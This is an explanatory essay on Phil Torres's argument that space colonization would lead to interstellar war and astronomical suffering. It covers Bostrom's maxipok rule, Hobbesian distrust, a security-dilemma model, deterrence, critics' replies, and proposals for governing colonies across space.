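# Torres's argument that space colonization would lead to war and vast suffering

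## What Torres argued, and against what

In June 2018 the writer Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, argued in the journal *Futures* that colonizing space would probably lead to catastrophic wars and enormous suffering. In Torres's view, human colonies would grow apart and distrust one another, with no government above them and no threat of retaliation reliable enough to keep the peace. Torres concluded that humanity should delay colonization for as long as it can.

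The paper's full title is *Space colonization and suffering risks: Reassessing the "maxipok rule"*. Maxipok is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb for what to aim for if one cares about the whole future of humanity. Torres thought that people who follow it had misjudged what expanding into space would lead to. Torres drew inspiration from *Dark Skies*, a book critical of space expansion that Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, did not publish until 2020. Torres acknowledged this in July 2018, when retelling the argument for general readers in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018).

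### Astronomical waste

The case Torres opposes starts with Bostrom's short 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom points out that the stars are burning and nobody is using their energy. A civilization spread across many galaxies could use it to support an immense number of people with lives worth living. Every year without such a civilization therefore means that people it could have supported never exist.

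Bostrom estimated how many lives delaying colonization would lose. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. He imagines a future civilization that surrounds each star with computers and runs human minds on them. He assumes that one star could power 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain needs 10^17, which gives 10^25 minds per star, or 10^38 across the supercluster. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means about 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 every second.

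Bostrom also gives a more cautious figure for readers who doubt that a computer could house a mind. It assumes 10 billion biological humans around an average star, which makes 10^23 people in the supercluster and over 10^13 potential lives lost per second of delay.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, gave a higher estimate of 10^46 lives per century, which Torres used in the Nautilus article. Ćirković still preferred it in his reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. Bostrom had set it aside because he wanted a lower bound, and this number assumes that a civilization could use all of the wasted energy. The choice of estimate makes little difference to the argument, because even the smallest is far larger than anything else a utilitarian would normally weigh.

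### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom considers and rejects the conclusion that we should get into space as fast as possible, although the philosopher John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), summarizes him as endorsing it. Bostrom argues that delay would lose a great deal, but never getting there would lose far more. Galaxies last for billions of years. If we assume for simplicity that the usable future is one billion years long, raising the chance of having it by one percentage point is worth about 10 million years. Any delay that people today could cause or prevent would run to years or decades. A careful civilization that sets out late therefore does better, in expectation, than a reckless one that sets out early, so Bostrom tells utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their top priority by a wide margin.

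Maxipok turns this priority into a rule. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, who argue against it in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), give the current wording: when pursuing the impartial good, one should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", and an OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. (The name abbreviates "maximize the probability of an OK outcome".)

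Anyone, utilitarian or not, can accept the reasoning if they think that value adds up across people and that a good life counts for as much in a million years as it does now. It works less well for someone who cares only about people who are alive today or will exist anyway. On that view, nobody loses by never being born, but people already alive could gain from moving quickly, since some of them might live to enjoy what space has to offer. Bostrom accepts that someone with this view would have to balance speed against safety.

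Torres attacks maxipok by attacking space colonization, though the rule's wording doesn't mention space. When Torres shared an essay with the same thesis on the web forum LessWrong, under the title *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?*, a reader objected that maxipok is mostly about preventing extinction. Torres replied that the purpose of avoiding existential catastrophe is to reach technological maturity, a state of something like total control over nature, and that nobody could reach it without colonizing space. On this reading, maxipok requires people to go to other stars eventually, though not necessarily soon.

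Bostrom's estimate also assumes that the lives he counts would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption because a civilization capable of colonizing the supercluster could very likely give its members at least the minimum they need for such a life. Torres challenges this assumption in Nautilus, asking whether those lives would be worth living or whether colonization would end in dystopia.

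### Two ways for the future to go wrong

The dispute turns on two kinds of disaster, which overlap but are easy to confuse.

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) introduced this definition and sorted such catastrophes into four types, with names adapted from T. S. Eliot. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", humans live on but can never develop into posthumans (descendants whom evolution or technology has made as different from us as another species). In a "shriek", posthumans arise but achieve only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value.

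Permanence matters in all four. Bostrom says that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be extremely horrible but not existential, because humanity could recover from it. An existential catastrophe can also happen without extinction. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an artificial intelligence that takes control of the world, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps *Homo sapiens* alive much as we conserve giant pandas.

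A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), use a somewhat different definition, which requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering, or at least the part of it that our actions could affect. They object that Bostrom's definition groups futures full of misery with futures that have nobody in them, although many people would think the first far worse.

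Althaus and Gloor give an example of an s-risk that is not an existential catastrophe. In a future that already contains 10^35 happy individuals, an event creates 10^25 unhappy ones, or one for every ten billion happy ones. Humanity's potential is almost entirely intact, so no existential catastrophe has happened. But 10^25 is about a hundred trillion times the number of humans who have ever been born, and they count the event as an s-risk. Conversely, if everyone died painlessly tomorrow, that would be an existential catastrophe but would create no astronomical suffering.

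This means that someone could follow maxipok faithfully, succeed, and still bring about more suffering than the world has ever contained. Althaus and Gloor had already singled out space colonization as a major way this might happen, because it could multiply the number of minds. They worried mainly about indifferent artificial intelligence and human-run futures that go badly, though they also mentioned rival factions that threaten to cause suffering as extortion. Torres focused instead on war between colonies.

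### Space as insurance

Most people who favour settling other planets have never heard of maxipok. They have a simpler reason, which is that a single disaster could wipe out a species confined to one planet. Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, says there is a humanitarian argument for making life "multiplanetary", so that humanity would survive if something terrible happened. Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA, speaks of the survival of the species. The physicist Stephen Hawking conjectured that we could face extinction if we failed to colonize space within a hundred years. Torres, arguing against this view in Nautilus, cites all three as its representatives.

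Ćirković sums up the idea by writing that "uniqueness is always more fragile than multiplicity", and simple arithmetic shows its appeal. Suppose, for illustration, that any inhabited planet has a one in 100 chance per century of losing its whole population. With one planet, that is also the chance of extinction. If disasters strike each planet independently, the chance of losing two planets in the same century is one in 10,000, and the chance of losing three is one in a million.

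Ćirković also uses risk analysts' traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid impact ending humanity is about one in 100 million per year. At that rate, one would expect about ten such impacts in the roughly one billion years before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. The estimate is uncertain, and Ćirković mentions a dissent by the risk researcher Seth Baum, who holds that nobody has studied well enough what a large impact would do to people. Ćirković also grants that shelters, food stocks and data banks could prolong humanity's stay on Earth. But he argues that nothing on the ground could protect people from some dangers, such as an old neutron star or a black hole on course for Earth, and that only people living elsewhere could survive them.

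Philosophers have relied on the insurance argument. Ian Stoner argued that we ought not to colonize Mars because settlers would disturb a place of great scientific value. Joseph Gottlieb replied, in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, that other considerations could outweigh this duty, and he relied on the value of colonies in reducing existential risk. A colony only provides that protection if it can survive without help from Earth, which would be difficult. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate that a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century to build.

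Torres does not dispute that humans must one day leave Earth if they are to outlive it, but questions whether leaving would reduce the total risk. The multiplication above works only if disasters strike each planet separately and a second inhabited planet creates no new danger for the first. Torres denies the second condition, arguing that colonies would endanger each other. In Nautilus, Torres concludes that in a colonized universe the probability of human annihilation "could actually rise rather than fall".

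### The steps of the argument

Stripped of its examples, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Colonies diverge. New environments, and above all the settlers' use of technology to alter their own bodies and minds, produce many posthuman species with their own cultures, politics and beliefs.
2. Divergence breeds distrust. Each colony arms in case the others attack, and the others read its defences as a threat (the "security dilemma").
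3. No common government can keep the peace, because a "Leviathan", Thomas Hobbes's name for such a power, could not act in time across the distances involved.
4. Deterrence is unreliable too, since there are too many possible attackers and their weapons are too destructive.
5. War follows, or else a permanent fear of it.
6. Humanity should therefore delay colonization as long as possible.

On the probability of step 5, Danaher sets out the argument with a modest conclusion, that colonists could not rule out a catastrophic war, but he admits that Torres sometimes seems to claim more. Torres does claim more in the closing pages of the *Futures* paper. In a passage that Ćirković quotes, Torres describes perpetual "existential anxiety", interrupted by open fighting between neighbours, as among "the most probable results" of colonization.

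Besides war, Torres expects that among so many future beings someone would run simulations full of minds in agony, or start new biospheres in which wild animals suffer as they do on Earth. This part of the argument depends only on there being a very large number of actors, not on a breakdown of trust between colonies.

In the Nautilus version, Torres explicitly assumes that no other species capable of colonizing the universe exists, so every party to these wars descends from us. This version ends more mildly than the paper, concluding that we should not take it for granted that space will make us safer and should think hard about what could go wrong before we go. In the *Futures* paper, Torres recommends replacing maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bostrom had counted the lives lost with every second of delay, but Torres calls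 every such second "immensely desirable", in a line Danaher quotes from the paper's conclusion.

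## The argument from political theory: why colonies might come to fear each other

### How colonies would grow apart

Torres begins with Darwinian evolution, which operates wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of descendants. Settlers on another planet or in an O'Neill cylinder, a large space habitat that rotates to produce artificial gravity, would meet these conditions. Animals that reach a new island evolve to differ from their mainland relatives, and Torres expects the same of people who settle new worlds.

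In Nautilus, however, Torres expects "cyborgization", the use of technology to alter bodies and brains, to matter much more than natural selection. Settlers could give themselves new emotions, lifespans and ways of thinking, and each settlement could develop its own language, religion and government. Ćirković rejects most of what follows in Torres's argument, but in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* he calls it "rather indisputable" that colonizing space would produce diversity. He still thinks it naive to expect a settlement on Mars to lead to new species and deadly conflict.

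Members of one species would then struggle to understand another's motives and decisions, and perhaps could not translate its language. They might even doubt that their neighbours were conscious. Torres compares this with kicking a stone down the street, which troubles nobody because stones feel no pain. Many philosophers tie moral concern to consciousness. Gottlieb, for example, holds that only a being capable of conscious experience can be better or worse off. People who agreed with him but could not tell whether their neighbours were conscious would not know whether destroying them harmed anyone.

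Torres thinks these conditions are enough to make colonies fear each other, even without making colonists hostile, because they take away the usual grounds for believing that a neighbour is harmless.

### Hobbes on distrust

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes gave the classic account of how distrust leads to violence. He begins with the claim that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. So nobody is strong enough to feel safe. He names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people fight over things they cannot share. Diffidence (distrust, in Hobbes's English) makes them fight for safety. Glory makes them fight for reputation, over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

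Torres's argument relies mainly on what Hobbes calls diffidence, meaning distrust. Hobbes thinks that people who cannot trust their neighbours have no better protection than "anticipation", which means overpowering others before they become dangerous. Even people who would be content with modest bounds must do this, because a few others enjoy conquest and would soon defeat anyone who only defended themselves.

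Hobbes also defines war more broadly than we usually do, as the whole period in which people know that others are willing to fight and have no assurance to the contrary. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days and not just a shower or two. By this definition, armed colonies could be at war without ever firing a shot. Torres's prediction of perpetual "existential anxiety" fits the definition well, but it is a weaker claim than a prediction that planets will be devastated.

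Scholars of international relations call a similar process among states the security dilemma. In Torres's version, you distrust your neighbour and start carrying a knife. She takes the knife as a threat and buys a gun, which seems to confirm your fears, even though both of you may have wanted peace throughout.

### Two peaceful colonies

A simple game, which is not Torres's own, illustrates the mechanism precisely. Two colonies, A and B, each choose whether to arm or refrain without knowing what the other will do. The numbers give the value of each outcome, first for A and then for B.

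| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither colony wants to dominate the other, since each gets more from mutual restraint (4) than from being the only one with weapons (3). But suppose A thinks the probability that B will refrain is p. A's expected payoff is then 4p if it refrains and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it arms. Refraining is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which requires p to be greater than 2/3.

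If A is 70 per cent confident that B will not arm, A does not arm either. At 60 per cent, A arms, even though neither colony's wishes have changed and no new weapon has appeared. B has the same payoffs, so it also arms once it expects A to. Each then gets 2 instead of 4, and neither can do better by disarming alone.

A may arm even if it is certain that B is peaceful. Suppose A sees a 40 per cent chance that B distrusts A enough to arm. Then p is 0.6, and A arms. So even if both colonies are peaceful and each knows that the other is, they will avoid arming only if each is also confident that the other trusts it. That confidence would be hard to establish between species that could barely talk to each other.

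Game theorists have studied the security dilemma with similar models, in which one side's arming gives the other more reason to arm. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) mention several in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. In one, by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, the temptation to strike first can grow faster than deterrence as a side acquires arms. Torres needs a result like this to get from an arms race to a war, because the game above ends with two armed colonies and no fighting.

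The threshold of 2/3 depends on the payoffs. If an unarmed colony facing an armed one could expect a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0, perhaps because it was hard to reach, the threshold would fall to 1/3. Colonies that are hard to attack can therefore stay at peace with much less trust.

### The Leviathan as a remedy

Hobbes's solution is for everyone to give up the use of force together and set up a common power that can punish anyone who breaks the agreement. Nobody has a reason to disarm alone, because that would leave them open to attack.

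To see why this works in the game, suppose a common power imposes a penalty worth 3 on any colony that arms. Arming then yields 0 if the other colony refrains and −1 if it arms, while refraining still yields 4 and 0 in the same two cases. Refraining is now better whatever the other colony does, so neither needs to trust the other. Torres cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who considers the Leviathan a major reason for the decline of violence in recent centuries. But Torres doubts that a cosmic government could reduce violence in the same way, because its messages and ships would arrive too late.

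Hobbes himself noticed that kings have no common power above them. He describes them in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointed at each other, forts on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' lands. But he says this does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without government, because kings protect the industry of their subjects. A colony with its own government and economy is much more like one of these kingdoms than like a lone individual. Hobbes's text therefore gives little reason to think that life among colonies with no common government must be unbearable.

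Torres's best answer is to point to the power of weapons. A seventeenth-century king could not kill his neighbour's whole population in a day. If colonies could do that to each other, even a strong colony would be as vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals, whom anyone might kill.

### Why deterrence might fail

Without a government, colonies could still try to keep the peace by threatening retaliation. Torres's first doubt is that a victim might not know whom to punish. There could be billions of posthuman species, a huge number of them close enough to be suspects.

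Baliga and colleagues analysed this attribution problem with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees only an imperfect signal of whether an attack has happened and who was responsible. She benefits from retaliating against the guilty party and is worse off if she retaliates against an innocent one. She may miss a real attack, perceive one that never happened or blame the wrong party. In 1998, for example, American investigators blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out.

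Doubt about who attacked weakens deterrence, because an attacker who may escape blame expects less punishment. In the model, if one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender also suspects the others less, so they become more aggressive too. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence exploited this when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. One belligerent colony could similarly draw suspicion away from many others.

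This is good support for the claim that deterrence would be weaker, but Torres goes further and argues that without a highly reliable way to identify attackers, a policy of deterrence is not credible and so is no policy at all. In the model, however, deterrence comes in degrees. Attackers still have to consider the chance of punishment, and the defender can strengthen deterrence by detecting more attacks (provided the culprits are not especially hard to identify) or by committing in advance to a plan of retaliation.

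Torres's second doubt is that even peaceful colonies might have a reason to strike first, because a neighbour might one day become dangerous. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, takes this danger seriously. He writes mainly about extraterrestrials but says his reasoning also applies to colonies and their home worlds. He recalls that in 1954 an American military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace. He also grants that colonies might be unable to verify each other's peaceful intentions across interstellar distances.

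Korhonen nevertheless thinks a first strike would be a reckless gamble. To escape punishment, the attacker must identify the right targets, hit them hard enough and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no third party able and willing to strike back. If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each condition, and the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.95^4, or about 81 per cent, which leaves an almost 19 per cent chance that someone hits back. If the attacker is only 90 per cent sure of each, that chance rises to about 34 per cent.

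Torres and Korhonen draw opposite conclusions from the presence of other colonies. Torres argues that an attacker would be harder to identify because there would be more suspects. Korhonen argues that colonies that saw an attack would have good reason to act against anyone willing to exterminate a neighbour.

His calculation omits the risk of mistaken identity, which is easy to add. If the survivors and witnesses identified the right culprit half the time, the chance of punishment in the first case would fall to about 9 per cent. Korhonen cites work on the United States and Russia that assumed the ability to destroy ten cities in retaliation was a credible deterrent for both. From this and some lower figures, he roughly estimates that an expected loss of 1 to 10 per cent of everything the attacker has could deter it. A 9 per cent chance of total destruction falls within that range. But with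 thousands of plausible suspects, the chance of identifying the right one might be far below half.

Deterrence also assumes that attackers want to survive. Torres imagines a suicidal cult, and colonies that adopt an extreme form of negative utilitarianism and try to end suffering by killing everyone who can suffer. Korhonen thinks even irrationally aggressive civilizations could probably be deterred, but his calculation does not include such civilizations, and a threat of death would do little to deter people who already want to die.

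### Democracy and trade

States on Earth have no world government either, and many of them live at peace. One theory is that democracies tend not to fight each other. Another, the "capitalist peace", is that countries that profit from trading with each other have more to lose by fighting. As Danaher reports in Philosophical Disquisitions, Torres replies that nothing guarantees that colonies will be democracies or that they will trade.

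This is true, but a safeguard can reduce the risk of war without covering every colony. In the game above, a shared form of government could make each colony more confident that the other will refrain, and trade could make peace more valuable. Korhonen thinks even civilizations at very different levels of development could gain from trade, because each could specialize in what it produces at the lowest relative cost. But Torres's earlier claims about divergence weaken the case for both safeguards. Posthumans might want nothing their neighbours could offer, and voters in one colony might not recognize another's institutions as democratic.

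### Two possible conclusions

Danaher reconstructs the core of the argument in three lines:

1. To keep the peace in space, we need an interstellar Leviathan, meaning some set of institutions that can maintain order.
2. We cannot build one.
3. Therefore, if we colonize space, we cannot avoid the possibility of a catastrophic interstellar war.

He finds three reasons in Torres's paper for the second premise: colonists would split into different species, distance would disrupt communication, and future weapons would undermine deterrence. The point about deterrence fits better under the first premise, because deterrence is a way of keeping the peace without a Leviathan. If deterrence, democracy or trade could do that, the first premise would be false, however hard it might be to govern the galaxy.

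The weak conclusion is that we cannot rule out war. Danaher warns that the strong conclusion, that war is likely, could make the argument less persuasive.

Every step of the argument supports the weak conclusion. Divergence makes dangerous misunderstandings possible, and the security dilemma explains how peaceful colonies could end up armed. The lack of a Leviathan removes one safeguard, and the attribution problem weakens another. Torres's reply about democracy and trade also supports the weak conclusion, because democracy and trade can't rule out war if they might be absent.

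These steps do not establish the strong conclusion that war is probable. Colonies may well be likely to diverge, but it does not follow that they are likely to fight. Torres would also need some idea of how often trust falls below the threshold and how often armed neighbours go on to fight. The game provides neither figure, and the attribution model shows only whether deterrence grows stronger or weaker.

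The best argument for the strong conclusion relies on the number of colonies. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair of neighbouring colonies has a one in 1,000 chance of war per century, independently of the others. With 1,000 such pairs, the chance of at least one war in a century is about 63 per cent. Any particular pair would still probably remain at peace, and the calculation does not show that most colonies would live in misery or that a war would spread to all of them.

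### Would posthumans still fight?

Ćirković thinks Torres is wrong about the psychology of posthumans. In his reply to Torres, he argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards relatives are products of natural selection, and that Hobbes was describing creatures with these traits. He expects postbiological beings, whose development no longer depends on biological evolution, to lose them, and asks what the "post" would mean if such beings kept the same drives.

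Ćirković expects postbiological civilizations to be much more peaceful than biological ones. His example comes from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploaded minds live in virtual cities. They can easily copy themselves, send the copies across the galaxy and later merge with those that are willing. They have no genes to pass on or relatives to favour, and they face no serious threat from their environment. Ćirković also used this example in an earlier paper, *Against the Empire* (2008), which disputes the idea that life always expands to fill every available niche.

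Ćirković has since restated the objection more harshly. In *The nutshell kings* (2022), he dismisses Hobbesian arguments about the distant future as "devoid of sense and rationality", although he accepts that people could use realistic weapons in an interplanetary or interstellar conflict.

The objection works well against glory, partly against competition, and barely against diffidence. The two colonies in the game have no aggressive instinct. Each prefers mutual restraint to a one-sided advantage, and arms only to avoid being caught defenceless. An uploaded mind that wants to go on existing, or to finish some project, could reason the same way.

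Ćirković concedes that conflict has other sources, including divergent goals and ideologies, but he replies that these may merely justify conflict rather than cause it, and that Torres has to prove that they are the dominant causes of war. This demand is fair if Torres claims that war is likely. If Torres claims only that we cannot rule war out, Ćirković would have to show that no posthumans anywhere would fight, and he argues only that they would be more peaceful.

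Ćirković also appeals to natural selection in answering Torres's argument, which allows for posthumans with all sorts of strange goals. He argues that a being devoted to making spaceships would easily defeat one devoted to making paperclips, and would be far more likely to leave descendants and fill the universe with its values. On this reasoning, selection would continue even after software replaced genes. It might then favour beings that are quick to arm, but it could equally favour cooperation. Korhonen cites simulations in which peaceful but vigilant groups do better in the long run than aggressive ones.

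### Is this an argument against diversity?

Ćirković also argues that Torres's reasoning would apply equally on Earth. As he summarizes it, colonization produces diversity, diversity inescapably leads to war and suffering, and colonization is therefore undesirable. But freedom and technology will make people on Earth more diverse too, so anyone who accepts the reasoning would have to oppose this diversity, and perhaps suppress it by force.

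He finds this repugnant. Liberals value free choice for its own sake, and free choice produces diversity. He blames history's worst atrocities, including the Holocaust and Stalin's purges, on attempts to impose uniformity. He also objects to a passage in which Torres seems to accept "the minor cost of some civilizational freedoms" in exchange for a Leviathan.

Gottlieb makes a similar comparison without the moral accusation. People will modify themselves with technology whether or not they leave Earth, so he asks whether doing so in space would be more dangerous. It might be less dangerous if people could do risky research in isolated facilities there. Still, he suspects there is a real problem, which he illustrates with the Belters of *The Expanse*, a series of novels by James S. A. Corey. The Belters are people born in the asteroid belt and on the moons of the outer planets. Their bodies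 and values have drifted from those of people on Earth, and they end up bombarding Earth with asteroids.

The best answer to Ćirković is that his summary leaves out government. In Torres's argument, diversity leads to distrust, and distrust leads to war only where neither a common power nor a credible threat can contain it. On Earth, people with very different beliefs can live on the same street because the police will come if someone calls them. It is therefore consistent to welcome diversity within a well-governed society and fear it among colonies with no common government. A common power also doesn't have to make everyone alike. Hobbes favoured an all-powerful monarch, but under his second law of nature people need only accept as much liberty against others as they would allow others against themselves.

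This answer works better within states than between them. Posthuman states on Earth would have no Leviathan above them either, and they would be much closer together. Torres can say that a world government is at least physically possible on Earth, but nobody has established one.

The charge of repression also has some force against Torres's recommendation to delay colonization for as long as possible. Someone would have to stop every government, company and sect from leaving, perhaps for many centuries. A body able to do that would resemble what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. Ćirković argues that any such plan to suppress colonization risks totalitarian rule. But he admits in a footnote that much of his complaint could apply to Bostrom's singleton too, so supporters of colonization who hope that a singleton will keep the peace face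 the same objection.

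## Evidence from physics and history: distance, government and weapons

Torres's claims about government and deterrence depend on how far apart the colonies are. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković objects that Torres conflates three very different projects: settling our own solar system, settling nearby stars, and travelling to other galaxies. The table shows how long a radio signal would take to cover some of these distances, and how long a ship would take at a quarter of the speed of light, a speed Torres uses as an example. The ship times don't include speeding up and slowing down.

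| From Earth to | Signal, one way | Ship at a quarter of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | up to about 20 minutes | under 2 hours |
| Pluto | about 5 hours | about 20 hours |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun | 4.2 years | about 17 years |
| Gliese 581, one of Torres's examples | 20.4 years | about 82 years |
| Andromeda Galaxy | 2.5 million years | 10 million years |

### Can anyone govern at such distances?

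In Nautilus, Torres argues that a government is useless if it responds too late. If you reported a robbery and the police took three weeks to come, you might as well live without a state. A signal sent from Earth in 2018 would reach Gliese 581 in 2038. A ship launched that year would get there around the end of the century, and Earth would not hear of its safe arrival until about 2120.

In 2019 Kevin Kohler used the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires to estimate how much delay a government can tolerate. His upper limits, which Gottlieb quotes, are about three months for a message to arrive and about six months for an army. A question and its answer would then take up to about six months, and troops would arrive within about nine months of a call for help.

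Gottlieb infers that the governable part of the universe extends around six light-months from its centre, which is hard to reconcile with the limits he quotes. A radio message covers only three light-months in three months, and an army would have to move at the speed of light to cover six light-months in six months. At a quarter of that speed, it would cover one and a half. However, the choice of radius doesn't change which of the places people might settle first would be governable. Mars and Pluto lie well inside all three distances, and Proxima Centauri, about 50 light-months away, lies far outside them. Even if a ship could travel 50 per cent faster than light, it would need more than two and a half years to get there.

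Four empires are a small sample, but they are better evidence than Ćirković offers for the opposite view. He says delays of years or decades between nearby stars would be comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people lived much longer, but Kohler's limit for messages is three months. Longer lives would not slow down a rebellion, though they might make rulers more patient.

Government looks much more feasible inside the solar system. In *Brightening the Skies*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2022) proposes an interplanetary federation, in which each colony would run its own affairs and a federal government would handle only what no colony could manage alone, such as keeping the peace between worlds. His model is the United States, which began as thirteen former colonies on the Atlantic coast and later added 37 states, including Hawaii in the middle of the Pacific. A message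 from Earth takes five hours to reach Pluto, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787.

This comparison applies to messages but not to soldiers. In 1787 troops could travel about as fast as a letter, whereas a spacecraft today takes about ten years to reach Pluto. Ships would have to be about 20 times faster to meet Kohler's six-month limit. That would be hard to achieve soon, but easy for a civilization with the starships Torres has in mind.

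Crawford cites the political theorist Hans Morgenthau, who observed that Americans thought of themselves as one people before they formed a common state. Crawford hopes that seeing Earth from space will help give humanity a similar sense of unity, but colonists would gradually lose it if Torres is right about how far they would diverge. Crawford wants colonies to belong to the federation from their founding, to avoid having to unite worlds that are already independent and hostile. This means building a federal government on Earth first, or at least alongside the colonies. His American example also includes a civil war, which he treats as the one significant exception to a long peace, but even one such war could be catastrophic if the two sides could throw asteroids at each other.

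An interstellar government would have to act without waiting for orders from home. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) accepts Torres's point that nobody could keep order across millions of light-years by watching for crimes and punishing them. It proposes that every ship leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a few basic rules. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and their property and does little else. Each AI would remain more powerful than anyone in its colony. It would stop the colonists from seizing others' resources, causing astronomical suffering or endangering the universe, and it would not let any ship leave without a copy of itself.

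If this worked, a Leviathan would not need fast communications, and Torres's argument from distance would fail. But nobody yet knows how to build such a system. A flaw shared by every copy would threaten all the colonies at once, while using many different designs would make it more likely that at least one failed. A bad set of rules could last indefinitely. The surveillance might have to cover every large industrial facility. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only its narrow code. The system would also have to be ready before settlers left, so anyone who relies on it has a reason to accept some of the delay that Torres recommends.

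### Could colonies destroy each other?

The weapons Torres lists are redirected asteroids, heavy rods dropped from orbit, "sun guns" that concentrate sunlight, lasers, and others we cannot yet imagine. Some of these would work only at short range, so distance would limit their use.

Daniel Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020), the book that inspired Torres, is mainly about the solar system. Deudney supports space science and satellites that monitor the environment and arms control, but he opposes colonies and asteroid mining. He fears that colonies would fight each other or Earth, that some would become tyrannies, and that their inhabitants might evolve into something hostile to us. He compares a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs", because weapons would be very powerful relative to the small areas where people lived. He also warns that giant lasers could strike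 across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles now cross the Earth.

Rendall quotes both warnings in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rendall replies that a bomb is no threat to an island nobody can reach, and that if the bomb takes a long time to arrive, the islanders can prepare. This reply is weaker near Earth, where travel times are shortest. But a common government is also most feasible there, so Deudney's evidence does little to support Torres's claim that nobody could keep order.

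Asteroids are the most worrying weapon on Torres's list, because people have a good reason to learn to deflect them anyway. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to push one towards it, a concern Crawford shares with Deudney. Gottlieb replies that we should also count the natural impacts that colonies would help prevent, since bases around the solar system could reach more asteroids and reach them sooner.

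On the traditional estimate, the natural risk is only about one in a million per century, so even perfect protection would remove very little danger. If the chance that someone successfully aims a large asteroid at Earth is higher than that, the technology for deflecting asteroids does more harm than good. Bases in space might also intercept some deliberate strikes, but somebody would still have to control the bases. The engineer Kenneth Roy, who reviewed *Dark Skies* in 2020 and disagrees with much of it, thinks supporters of colonization need to explain how they would stop even one deranged person with an asteroid or a starship.

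Roy exaggerates in saying that a space shuttle moving at a tenth of the speed of light would be a "planet killer". A 100-tonne shuttle would hit with the energy of about 10,000 megatons of TNT, roughly 200 times that of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested but thousands of times less than that of the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. But a million-tonne colony ship at the same speed would come close to the lower estimates for that asteroid.

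Ćirković still thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in a war between stars. An invading fleet would be years from its supplies, while the defenders would know their own system and could concentrate their forces. If they were losing, they could destroy whatever the invaders had come to take. Plunder would also make little sense, because there would be billions of undefended stars.

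These are good reasons to doubt that colonies would fight for territory or loot. They matter less if a colony attacks out of fear, because it then doesn't need to land troops or bring anything home. A projectile can still kill after travelling for 80 years, even though a police force that took that long to arrive would be useless. Planets are easy targets because their orbits are predictable. A habitat with engines could move out of the way, and defenders on a planet might detect the projectile in time to deflect it.

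According to Rendall, optics does not rule out "death rays" between stars. In principle, a perfect mirror about eight kilometres wide at Proxima Centauri could send a beam of near-infrared light that was no wider than the Earth when it arrived. But doubling the energy that Earth receives from the Sun would take nearly 10,000 times as much power as humanity now uses. A moving target would be harder still, because the attackers would see it where it had been 4.2 years earlier and their beam would take another 4.2 years to arrive. One reader of Rendall's post cited an estimate that, against a target that can react, lasers are effective only within about one light-second, which is less than the distance to the Moon.

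Torres's *Futures* paper mentions weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling apart all the stars in the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, as much as would be released by converting more than 3,000 stars like the Sun entirely into energy. Including dark matter would make the figure about ten times larger. He knows of no process that could supply so much energy, and the stars would take tens or hundreds of millions of years to disperse, leaving plenty of time to prepare. This is a strong objection to weapons that scatter a galaxy's stars, but an attacker could kill everyone in a galaxy without moving its stars.

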